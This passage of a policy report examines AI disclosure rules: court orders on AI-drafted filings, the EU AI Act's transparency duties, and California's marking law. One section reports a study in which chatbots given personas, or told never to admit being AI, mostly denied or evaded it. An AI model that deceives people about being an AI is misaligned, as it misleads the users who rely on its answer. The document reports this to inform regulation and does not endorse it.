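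Vagueness is a second problem. Benjamin's guide exempted Microsoft Word's spell checker but not Microsoft's Copilot assistant, and Westlaw's traditional searches but not its generative research tool, so a lawyer could move from an exempt feature to a covered one within the same program. Orders that refer only to "AI" are even less clear, because Westlaw and its competitor Lexis have used AI to rank search results for decades. Gabriel Fuentes, a federal magistrate judge in Illinois, withdrew a standing order after almost a year as unnecessary and slightly burdensome, according to Law360's *Tracking Federal Judge Orders On Artificial Intelligence*. The Fifth Circuit, another federal appeals court, dropped a proposed certificate in June 2024 after lawyers commented that they were already responsible for accuracy.

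People without lawyers have the most to lose from a badly designed rule of either kind. AI can write them a polished brief that they couldn't have written themselves, but they are less likely than a lawyer to know that the cases in it may not exist. They may also not know about a judge's standing order. The New York committee found that courts mostly only warned them, but a Missouri court dismissed one person's appeal and imposed a $10,000 sanction. A duty to verify can be harder on them than a duty to disclose, since disclosing takes a sentence and verifying takes access to a legal database and some skill in reading cases. One Texas court requires every filer, including people representing themselves, to certify that a lawyer licensed in Texas has verified any AI-generated material, which people who can't afford a lawyer may be unable to do.

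A duty that an ordinary person could meet would be narrower. Florida's promise that cited cases exist and are accurately cited comes fairly close to that, especially if the court website lets people look up cases for free.

### Whether compelled disclosure violates free speech

In *Hessert v. Street Dog Coalition*, a plaintiff asked Judge Wang to set aside her certification order. He argued that it compelled speech in violation of the First Amendment, denied him due process and equal protection, intruded on protected legal work and amounted to legislating from the bench. In April 2026 she ruled that "these arguments are without merit" and denied the request.

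The ruling dealt with all of them in that one sentence. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Constitutional Problem with Compelling AI Disclosures in Court Filings* (2026) supplied the reasoning that the judge left out. It said that courts routinely require lawyers to include statements in their briefs, such as word counts and who paid for an outside party's brief, and that free speech rules generally don't limit such requirements. It acknowledged that forcing lawyers to express a viewpoint might be different.

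One trial judge's ruling on a challenge to her own order doesn't bind other courts, but the blog's reasoning is strong enough that other judges will probably agree. That reasoning rests on judges' unusual control over speech in their own proceedings, so it would not settle whether a legislature can make a tax adviser or a newspaper disclose AI use.

### Exempting arguments but not evidence

Denning's *Artificial Intelligence, Local Orders, and the Courts* describes an order that Judge Martin McGee revised in December 2025 for Cabarrus County, North Carolina. Lawyers and parties must disclose the use of AI to generate or alter evidence, generally 90 days before trial, but not its use to help draft pleadings and other arguments. The order includes a chart of common situations, which should reduce disputes about what must be disclosed.

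The distinction fits the theory well. An opponent can test a legal argument by reading the cases it cites, so a rule that holds the signer responsible is enough. But if a driver submits as evidence a blurry collision video sharpened with AI, the other side sees a clear license plate, and only the driver knows whether the camera recorded those characters or the software guessed them. Once the driver discloses the AI, the opponent can ask for the original recording and compare the two.

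A judge also learns more from disclosure when AI use is rare. Suppose AI has altered 2% of the recordings offered as evidence, and 10% of the altered recordings are misleading, compared with 1% of the others. A judge who knows only these rates should estimate the chance that any one recording is misleading at about 1.2%. Learning that AI altered the recording should raise that estimate to 10%. In the earlier example, the label on the tax opinion raised the estimate by only 0.2 percentage points.

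The 90 days also matter because an opponent needs time to hire an expert. According to the order, learning of the problem during trial "may deprive litigants of a fair opportunity to be heard". New York's policy against disclosure likewise does not cover evidence. Neither approach will make someone who fabricates a recording admit it, but a missed deadline would give the judge a simple reason to exclude the recording.

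### Fewer invented cases

Damien Charlotin, a French data consultant who tracks court cases involving invented citations, found that the number of such cases fell worldwide in 2026. Charlotin attributes the decline to greater awareness and better AI models. The drop cannot yet be credited to disclosure rules or verification rules.

The timing makes it hard to tell whether either kind of rule works. Judges began requiring disclosure in 2023, and *Judges AI Orders Keep Trickling In As Fake Citations Persist* described new orders still arriving in 2025 alongside new invented cases. The main statewide verification rules took effect in June 2026, and the Tenth Circuit's has not yet taken effect. Models also improved for all lawyers, including those in courts with no rule about AI. A count of known cases includes only fakes that someone noticed and a judge wrote about, and judges may write about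 them less often as the problem becomes familiar.

Comparing courts would help show whether disclosure reduces fake citations, but most disclosure orders also required lawyers to certify their citations. If fake citations had been rarer in Miami-Dade than in Florida circuits without an order, either requirement could have been the reason. Researchers would need courts that required only disclosure and courts that required only verification. They would also need to check every brief's citations against a database, including briefs that nobody complained about. Invented cases are easy to look up, so researchers could check filings from before and after each rule took effect.

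A national rule settling the question for the federal courts looks unlikely soon. According to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*, federal officials trying to write AI rules are moving toward shelving the project after objections about the burden on lawyers and disagreement over how to define AI.

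## What current AI laws require of developers and users

Court rules bind only the people who file papers with a court. Two broader disclosure laws, one in the European Union and one in California, took effect in August 2026. Most of their requirements apply to developers, and neither law requires a tax adviser to tell a private client about using AI.

### What the EU requires of developers

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024, and its main disclosure rules, in Article 50, began to apply on August 2, 2026. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain in detail how the Commission interprets these rules. The guidelines aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) expects national authorities to use them as their main reference.

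Article 50 creates four duties:

| Who is bound | What they must do | Who can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Design chatbots and AI agents so that people know they are dealing with AI | Anyone who interacts with the system |
| Developer | Mark generated text, images, audio and video in a form software can read, and make detection possible | Anyone who checks |
| User | Say when a system is reading people's emotions or sorting them by their physical traits | The people exposed to it |
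| User | Label deep fakes, and AI text published to inform the public on matters of public interest | Viewers and readers |

Anyone can file a complaint with the national authorities that enforce these duties. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the lower amount applies.

The duty to mark AI output applies to private work. If a chatbot drafts the company owner's tax opinion, its developer has to mark the text and make sure the owner can get a tool that detects the mark. The European Commission exempts business software only if the output is strictly technical and stays inside the organization, so a tax opinion sent to a client isn't exempt. Developers must also mark summaries and substantially rewritten passages, but not grammar corrections, translations or computer code.

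The owner may still learn little. Developers only have to use marking methods that are feasible and generally accepted, and those methods are weakest for text. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000 (Becker)* (2026), an analysis for state legislators, notes that standards for marking images and video have progressed, but that how to mark text is far less clear. A mark stored in a file's metadata disappears when the adviser pastes the words into a new document. Marks, like detectors, also miss AI use that was limited to finding the rulings.

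In July 2026, the EU amended the AI Act with a package called the Digital Omnibus. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), developers of systems already on the market before August 2 had until December 2 to add marks, while developers of newer systems had to comply immediately.

The notice that a chatbot is AI must appear by the start of the first interaction. The European Commission does not accept a notice that appears only in the terms and conditions, a vague label such as "assistant", or a general statement that a website uses AI. An AI agent that emails someone should disclose that it is AI and whom it is acting for. If an adviser has AI draft an email, reads it properly and sends it personally, no notice is required because the client is dealing with the adviser.

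Advisers may not get a notice either. The duty doesn't cover search tools that don't generate content, or decision-support software that shows a result but doesn't allow an exchange with the user. An adviser could use AI inside a research database without knowing it, as the IRS office warned.

### How reliably chatbots identify themselves

A developer can give the required notice with a banner above the chat window. Phone callers can't see a banner, and a company that builds the chatbot into its own app can leave the banner out. The chatbot's answer when someone asks whether it is human therefore matters too.

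In *Disclosure by Design*, Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026) put this question to six AI models. They worded it 20 ways, under 35 sets of background instructions, and repeated each combination ten times, for 7,000 text answers per model. They counted an answer as disclosure only if it clearly stated that the system was AI, and they counted evasive answers as failures.

Most models disclosed that they were AI nearly every time when their instructions described a helpful assistant, although one, Hume's EVI, did so much less often. When the instructions gave the model a persona, such as a 20-year-old woman called Jane, the rate fell below 50% for most models. Instructions to stay in character lowered it further, and every model disclosed less than 1.5% of the time when instructed never to say it was AI. Adding the sentence "Always disclose you are AI when asked" raised the rate, but it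 stayed below 25% under hostile instructions.

The tests used GPT-4o and other models that newer systems have since overtaken, and each test was a single question in English, so current disclosure rates may be better. Two of the models were also tested with spoken questions, and GPT-4o disclosed more often by voice than in text, so a developer can't assume that results from a text test apply to its phone service.

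Whoever writes a chatbot's instructions largely controls whether it admits to being AI, and that is often a business using another developer's model. Under the EU guidelines, a company that modifies another developer's system and offers it under its own name takes on the developer's duties. The Act can therefore apply to a business that makes its chatbot deny being AI, but a fraudster will ignore it. Gausen and colleagues suggest that developers train models to say truthfully whether they are AI, whatever their instructions say, as they already train them to refuse harmful requests.

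### Reviewing text instead of labeling it

Under Article 50 of the EU AI Act, anyone who uses AI to write or alter text that informs the public on a matter of public interest must label it. The text doesn't need a label if a person has reviewed it and a person or organization takes editorial responsibility for publishing it.

The European Commission interprets "review" to mean that someone with relevant knowledge examines the substance of the text, which includes at least checking the facts. Correcting the spelling, signing off quickly, or having another AI system review the text doesn't count. If AI changes the substance after the review, the text needs a label again. The publisher should also make the name and contact details of whoever is responsible easy to find.

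A label used only for unreviewed text is far more useful than one that reads "AI used". If the EU rule covered the tax opinions in the earlier made-up example and everyone obeyed it, an opinion with a label would have a 20% chance of a serious error, and the absence of a label would lower the client's estimate from 5.8% to 2.7%. The rule resembles the policy that Bertomeu and colleagues found efficient, which requires firms to reveal only bad news.

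The exemption's weakness is that a publisher who skipped the review can claim to have done it. An authority would probably discover this the way judges do, through a mistake that a reviewer should have caught. If a report on public administration like the one Deloitte wrote for the Australian government appeared in the EU today without a label, Deloitte would presumably argue that its staff had reviewed it. The fabricated references would be strong evidence that nobody had checked the facts, so the exemption probably wouldn't apply. The government department would have no disclosure duty, because a client that commissions work without controlling how AI is used isn't a user under the Act.

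Fines may be too small to deter small publishers. A financial newsletter with €200,000 in annual revenue faces a fine of at most €6,000. If it keeps €10,000 a year in subscriptions by not labeling unreviewed AI articles, it gains by breaking the rule even if an authority fines it every year.

The rule doesn't cover the tax opinion, because text counts as published only if a fairly large and open-ended group of people can read it. The guidelines' examples of text that needs no label include client advice on regulatory compliance that a consultant has altered with AI. An AI-altered article about diets and disease on a lifestyle website, however, needs a label or a review. This distinction follows from Article 50's main purpose, which is to prevent large-scale deception and misinformation. But a false claim in a tax opinion has only one reader who might notice it, compared with thousands for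 a public article.

### California's hidden marks

California's AI Transparency Act puts its main duties on developers and none on the professionals who use their systems. The legislature passed it in 2024, it took effect on August 2, 2026, and Senate Bill 1000 rewrote it on September 30. The new text, reproduced in CalMatters (2026), covers anyone who produces a generative AI system that the public can use in California.

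Such a developer must, where technically feasible, put a hidden mark in images, video and audio that its system creates or alters. The mark must identify the developer, the system and its version, the date and time, and whether the system created or altered the content. It must also include a unique identifier and be extremely difficult to remove. The developer must offer the public a free tool that reads the marks, or direct people to another company's tool. Small changes such as cropping or adjusting the brightness don't require a mark.

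California's AI Transparency Act doesn't require developers to mark AI-generated text, such as a legal brief, a discharge letter or a tax opinion. A California developer must mark such text if it also offers its system in the EU.

Before SB 1000, developers also had to give their customers the option of adding a visible label. Senator Becker, who wrote the bill, argued that visible labels make people assume everything without one is authentic. Buyers on the art platform that labeled AI work automatically seem to have assumed this.

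The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. If a court counted one violation a day, a developer that ignored the law for a year would owe about $1.8 million. Under the EU's rules, a developer with €10 billion in revenue could be fined up to €300 million.

SB 1000 also covers companies that license a system and remove the marking. A developer that knows a licensee has done this has 72 hours to end the license or notify the licensee. A notified licensee then has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it, and to report back. If it doesn't, the developer must report it to the state attorney general. But developers don't have to monitor their licensees, so they have a reason not to check, just as firms that must publish their test results have a reason not to test.

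Duties under California's law will extend to large online platforms and sites that host AI systems for download on January 1, 2027, and to makers of cameras and recorders on January 1, 2028, according to TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative*. The hosting sites will not be allowed to knowingly offer systems that omit the required marks, according to CalMatters' summary of the 2025 amendment. The camera rules are meant to attach proof of origin to genuine recordings. If they work, a driver with a genuine collision video could show that a camera recorded it, a kind of proof that people who write without AI lack.

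Washington State has passed a similar marking law, which takes effect on February 1, 2027. It applies only to developers with more than a million monthly users in the state, according to Pao and colleagues.

### Patients, job applicants and borrowers

The rules that come closest to high-stakes work cover particular situations, and they differ on whether human review removes the duty to disclose.

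In health care, California's AB 3030, which took effect in January 2025, covers clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write to patients about their health. Each message must include a notice that AI generated it and explain how to reach a human, unless a licensed professional has read and reviewed it. By contrast, Texas's SB 1188, a 2025 law, requires practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to tell the patient even if they have checked the result. Texas patients are therefore told about AI more often, but the California notice is more useful because it also means nobody qualified has vouched for the message.

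Therapy rules are stricter because the AI may replace the professional. Utah requires suppliers of mental health chatbots to disclose at several points in the conversation that the chatbot isn't human, according to Pao and colleagues. In 2025 Illinois went further and prohibited AI from providing therapy, though licensed therapists can still use it for tasks such as scheduling. Repeated notices suit therapy because a person in distress may forget a notice from the start of a long conversation. The experiment with personas also suggests that a chatbot designed to seem like a caring friend is one of the least likely to disclose that it is an AI.

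Under the EU AI Act, a company that uses a high-risk AI system to make or help make a decision about someone will have to tell that person. High-risk uses include hiring and credit scoring. This duty was due to start in August 2026, but according to Lewis Silkin, the Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. Until December 2027, a European job applicant has no right under the Act to know that software ranked the applications.

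The stricter rule makes sense here because rejected applicants see only the rejection and have no reason to question software they don't know about, whereas readers can compare a published article with other sources.

American rules on hiring and credit vary. Connecticut's SB 5 includes notices about AI in employment decisions, according to Pao and colleagues. California's SB 947, which the governor signed on September 30, 2026, instead bars employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or fire workers, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). Its effect will depend on how much a manager has to do before a decision stops being "solely" automated. A manager who approves 50 dismissals in an hour hasn't examined them properly. The EU guidelines show that a regulator can define human review more precisely than the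 word "solely" does.

Lenders have a different kind of duty, which long predates generative AI. They must tell rejected applicants the specific and accurate reasons for the rejection, and Pao and colleagues note that the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has emphasized that this applies to lenders that use AI. An applicant who learns that the lender counted a missed payment in March can check whether it happened, but can do little with the knowledge that AI assessed the application. The duty also works whether or not the lender reveals that it used AI, and it discourages lenders from using systems whose decisions they can't explain.

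### Why developers and users need different duties

A developer can mark a draft as AI-generated without the adviser's cooperation, but only the adviser knows whether anyone reviewed it. If a rule binds only developers, readers can therefore learn that AI was used but not whether anyone reviewed the draft. If it binds only users, readers have to trust them on both points.

Marks make users' statements easier to check. If marks survive in 40% of AI-drafted opinions and one client in four runs a detector, an adviser who falsely denies using AI has a 10% chance of being caught. If hiding AI use gains the adviser $200, as in the earlier example, a $2,000 penalty is enough to offset that gain, compared with $4,000 when the chance of being caught was 5%. Marks would help less in practice, because advisers who want to hide AI use will learn to retype the text, and the marks will mostly expose careless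 ones.

A mark is also better evidence than a detector's guess about style, because human writing doesn't normally contain one, but it isn't conclusive. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection warns that someone can run a genuine photo through an AI system and get the same photo back with a mark. Similarly, a chatbot could mark an opinion that an adviser wrote alone and pasted in for proofreading, even though the EU rules don't require a mark in that case. A regulator that finds a mark should therefore ask the adviser what the AI did before imposing a penalty.

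Both laws limit how much a mark can reveal about people. The European Commission holds that marks should show how content was made, not who made it, and California's tools may not display a person's personal information without their consent. A managing partner therefore can't use marks to find out which employee pasted a client's papers into a chatbot. Neither Article 50 nor the California Act requires developers to give firms a record of their own staff's AI use, which would most directly help a firm that doesn't know about that use.

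The marks California requires on AI-generated pictures and recordings include the system's version and the date. Clients would need those details to trace work that came from a faulty version, but the rule doesn't cover written opinions.

Outside auditors could provide some information that marks can't. California, Connecticut and Virginia have each set up a framework for independent organizations to check AI systems, according to WilmerHale. An adviser could learn from an auditor's report how often a research tool invents citations, but the report wouldn't show a client whether the adviser had checked for them.

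### Who lobbied, and what they got

By June 2026, the California Senate had passed SB 1000 by 33 votes to 1, and nobody had registered opposition to it. Lobbyists argued about the bill's details, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection summarizes their positions.

TechNet, a trade group for technology companies, welcomed the end of the visible label option, which it called unfeasible. It also wanted an exemption for AI sold to businesses, arguing that developers can't control what business customers generate. It asked that licensees be responsible for their own compliance and that developers be freer to use data from their verification tools.

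The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, a campaign group, wanted the visible label option restored because consumers can read a label more easily than they can run a tool. It also objected to a vague exemption for "interactive experiences".

Only Disability Rights California pointed out that some people with conditions such as ALS speak through an AI voice, and that a mark would present their own words as synthetic and might reveal their disability.

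The final text gave each of them something. Developers no longer have to offer visible labels, and licensees now have duties of their own, but the text omits the business exemption that TechNet wanted. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) reports that the exemptions for television, streaming, film and "interactive experiences" are gone. Video games kept their exemption after the industry negotiated with the bill's author. Systems that mainly serve as assistive technology are exempt until 2029, and a developer that falsely claims this exemption faces a $50,000 penalty. Once the exemption ends, the hidden mark must state that the system is assistive, which may reveal what Disability Rights California wanted to protect.

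On balance, SB 1000 probably helped established developers. The original Act applied only to systems with more than a million monthly users, so the largest firms had to comply anyway. SB 1000 removed that threshold, so their smaller rivals now face the same fixed costs, though they can reduce these by using another company's verification tool. The EU's voluntary code of practice may have a similar effect. Companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the marking and labeling rules. The European Commission expects companies that don't sign to explain their own methods, for example by comparing them with the code point by point, and warns that they may get more requests for information. Large companies can more easily afford the extra work.

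The arguments the committee quotes concern cost, liability and privacy, but not trade secrets, probably because a mark reveals almost nothing about how a system works. Trade secrets matter more for another California law, AB 2013, which requires developers to publish information about their training data, including its sources and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. Elon Musk's company xAI sued, arguing that the law would force it to reveal trade secrets. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law, reasoning that consumers could use the information to judge a model's quality. As Pao and colleagues note, the ruling didn't decide the whole case, and xAI is appealing.

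Employers fought harder over SB 947 than developers did over SB 1000. California's labor federation sponsored SB 947 and won, despite opposition led by the state chamber of commerce, which argued that the bill had "overly broad definitions or undefined standards". Meanwhile, WilmerHale reports, the heads of leading AI companies met President Trump in Washington to endorse a federal approach that prefers self-regulation to government oversight. Developers who accept marking rules in California may still hope for lighter rules nationally.

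### What the laws leave out

Each rule addresses a particular reason why voluntary disclosure fails:

| Rule | Why people would otherwise not find out | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| EU and California marks | Nobody can disprove a false denial | Retyped text and AI research; in California, all text |
| EU and Utah chatbot notices | People don't suspect that AI is involved | Professionals who pass on AI output themselves |
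| EU label on unreviewed public text | Publishers lose readers by admitting it | Private advice |
| EU and Connecticut notices about decisions | People don't know there is anything to ask about | In the EU, everything until December 2027 |
| California notice on patient messages | Clinics fear that patients will trust them less | Messages that a professional reviewed |
| Reasons for refusing credit | "AI used" would tell applicants too little | Work that isn't a decision about the recipient |

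None of these rules requires a lawyer to tell a client that AI drafted a contract, an accountant to tell a company owner that AI drafted a tax opinion, an auditor to tell investors that AI read the leases, or an engineer to tell a private client that AI was used in a safety report. In each case the recipient gets the work from a professional, not directly from the AI, and legislators seem to have assumed that the professional's existing duties are enough.

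Professional rules cover some of what the law leaves out, as the IRS alert does for tax advisers, but mostly by requiring people to check the work. If the company owner lives in the EU, the AI Act gives them a hidden mark to look for, but it will be there only if the adviser left enough of the AI's text intact.
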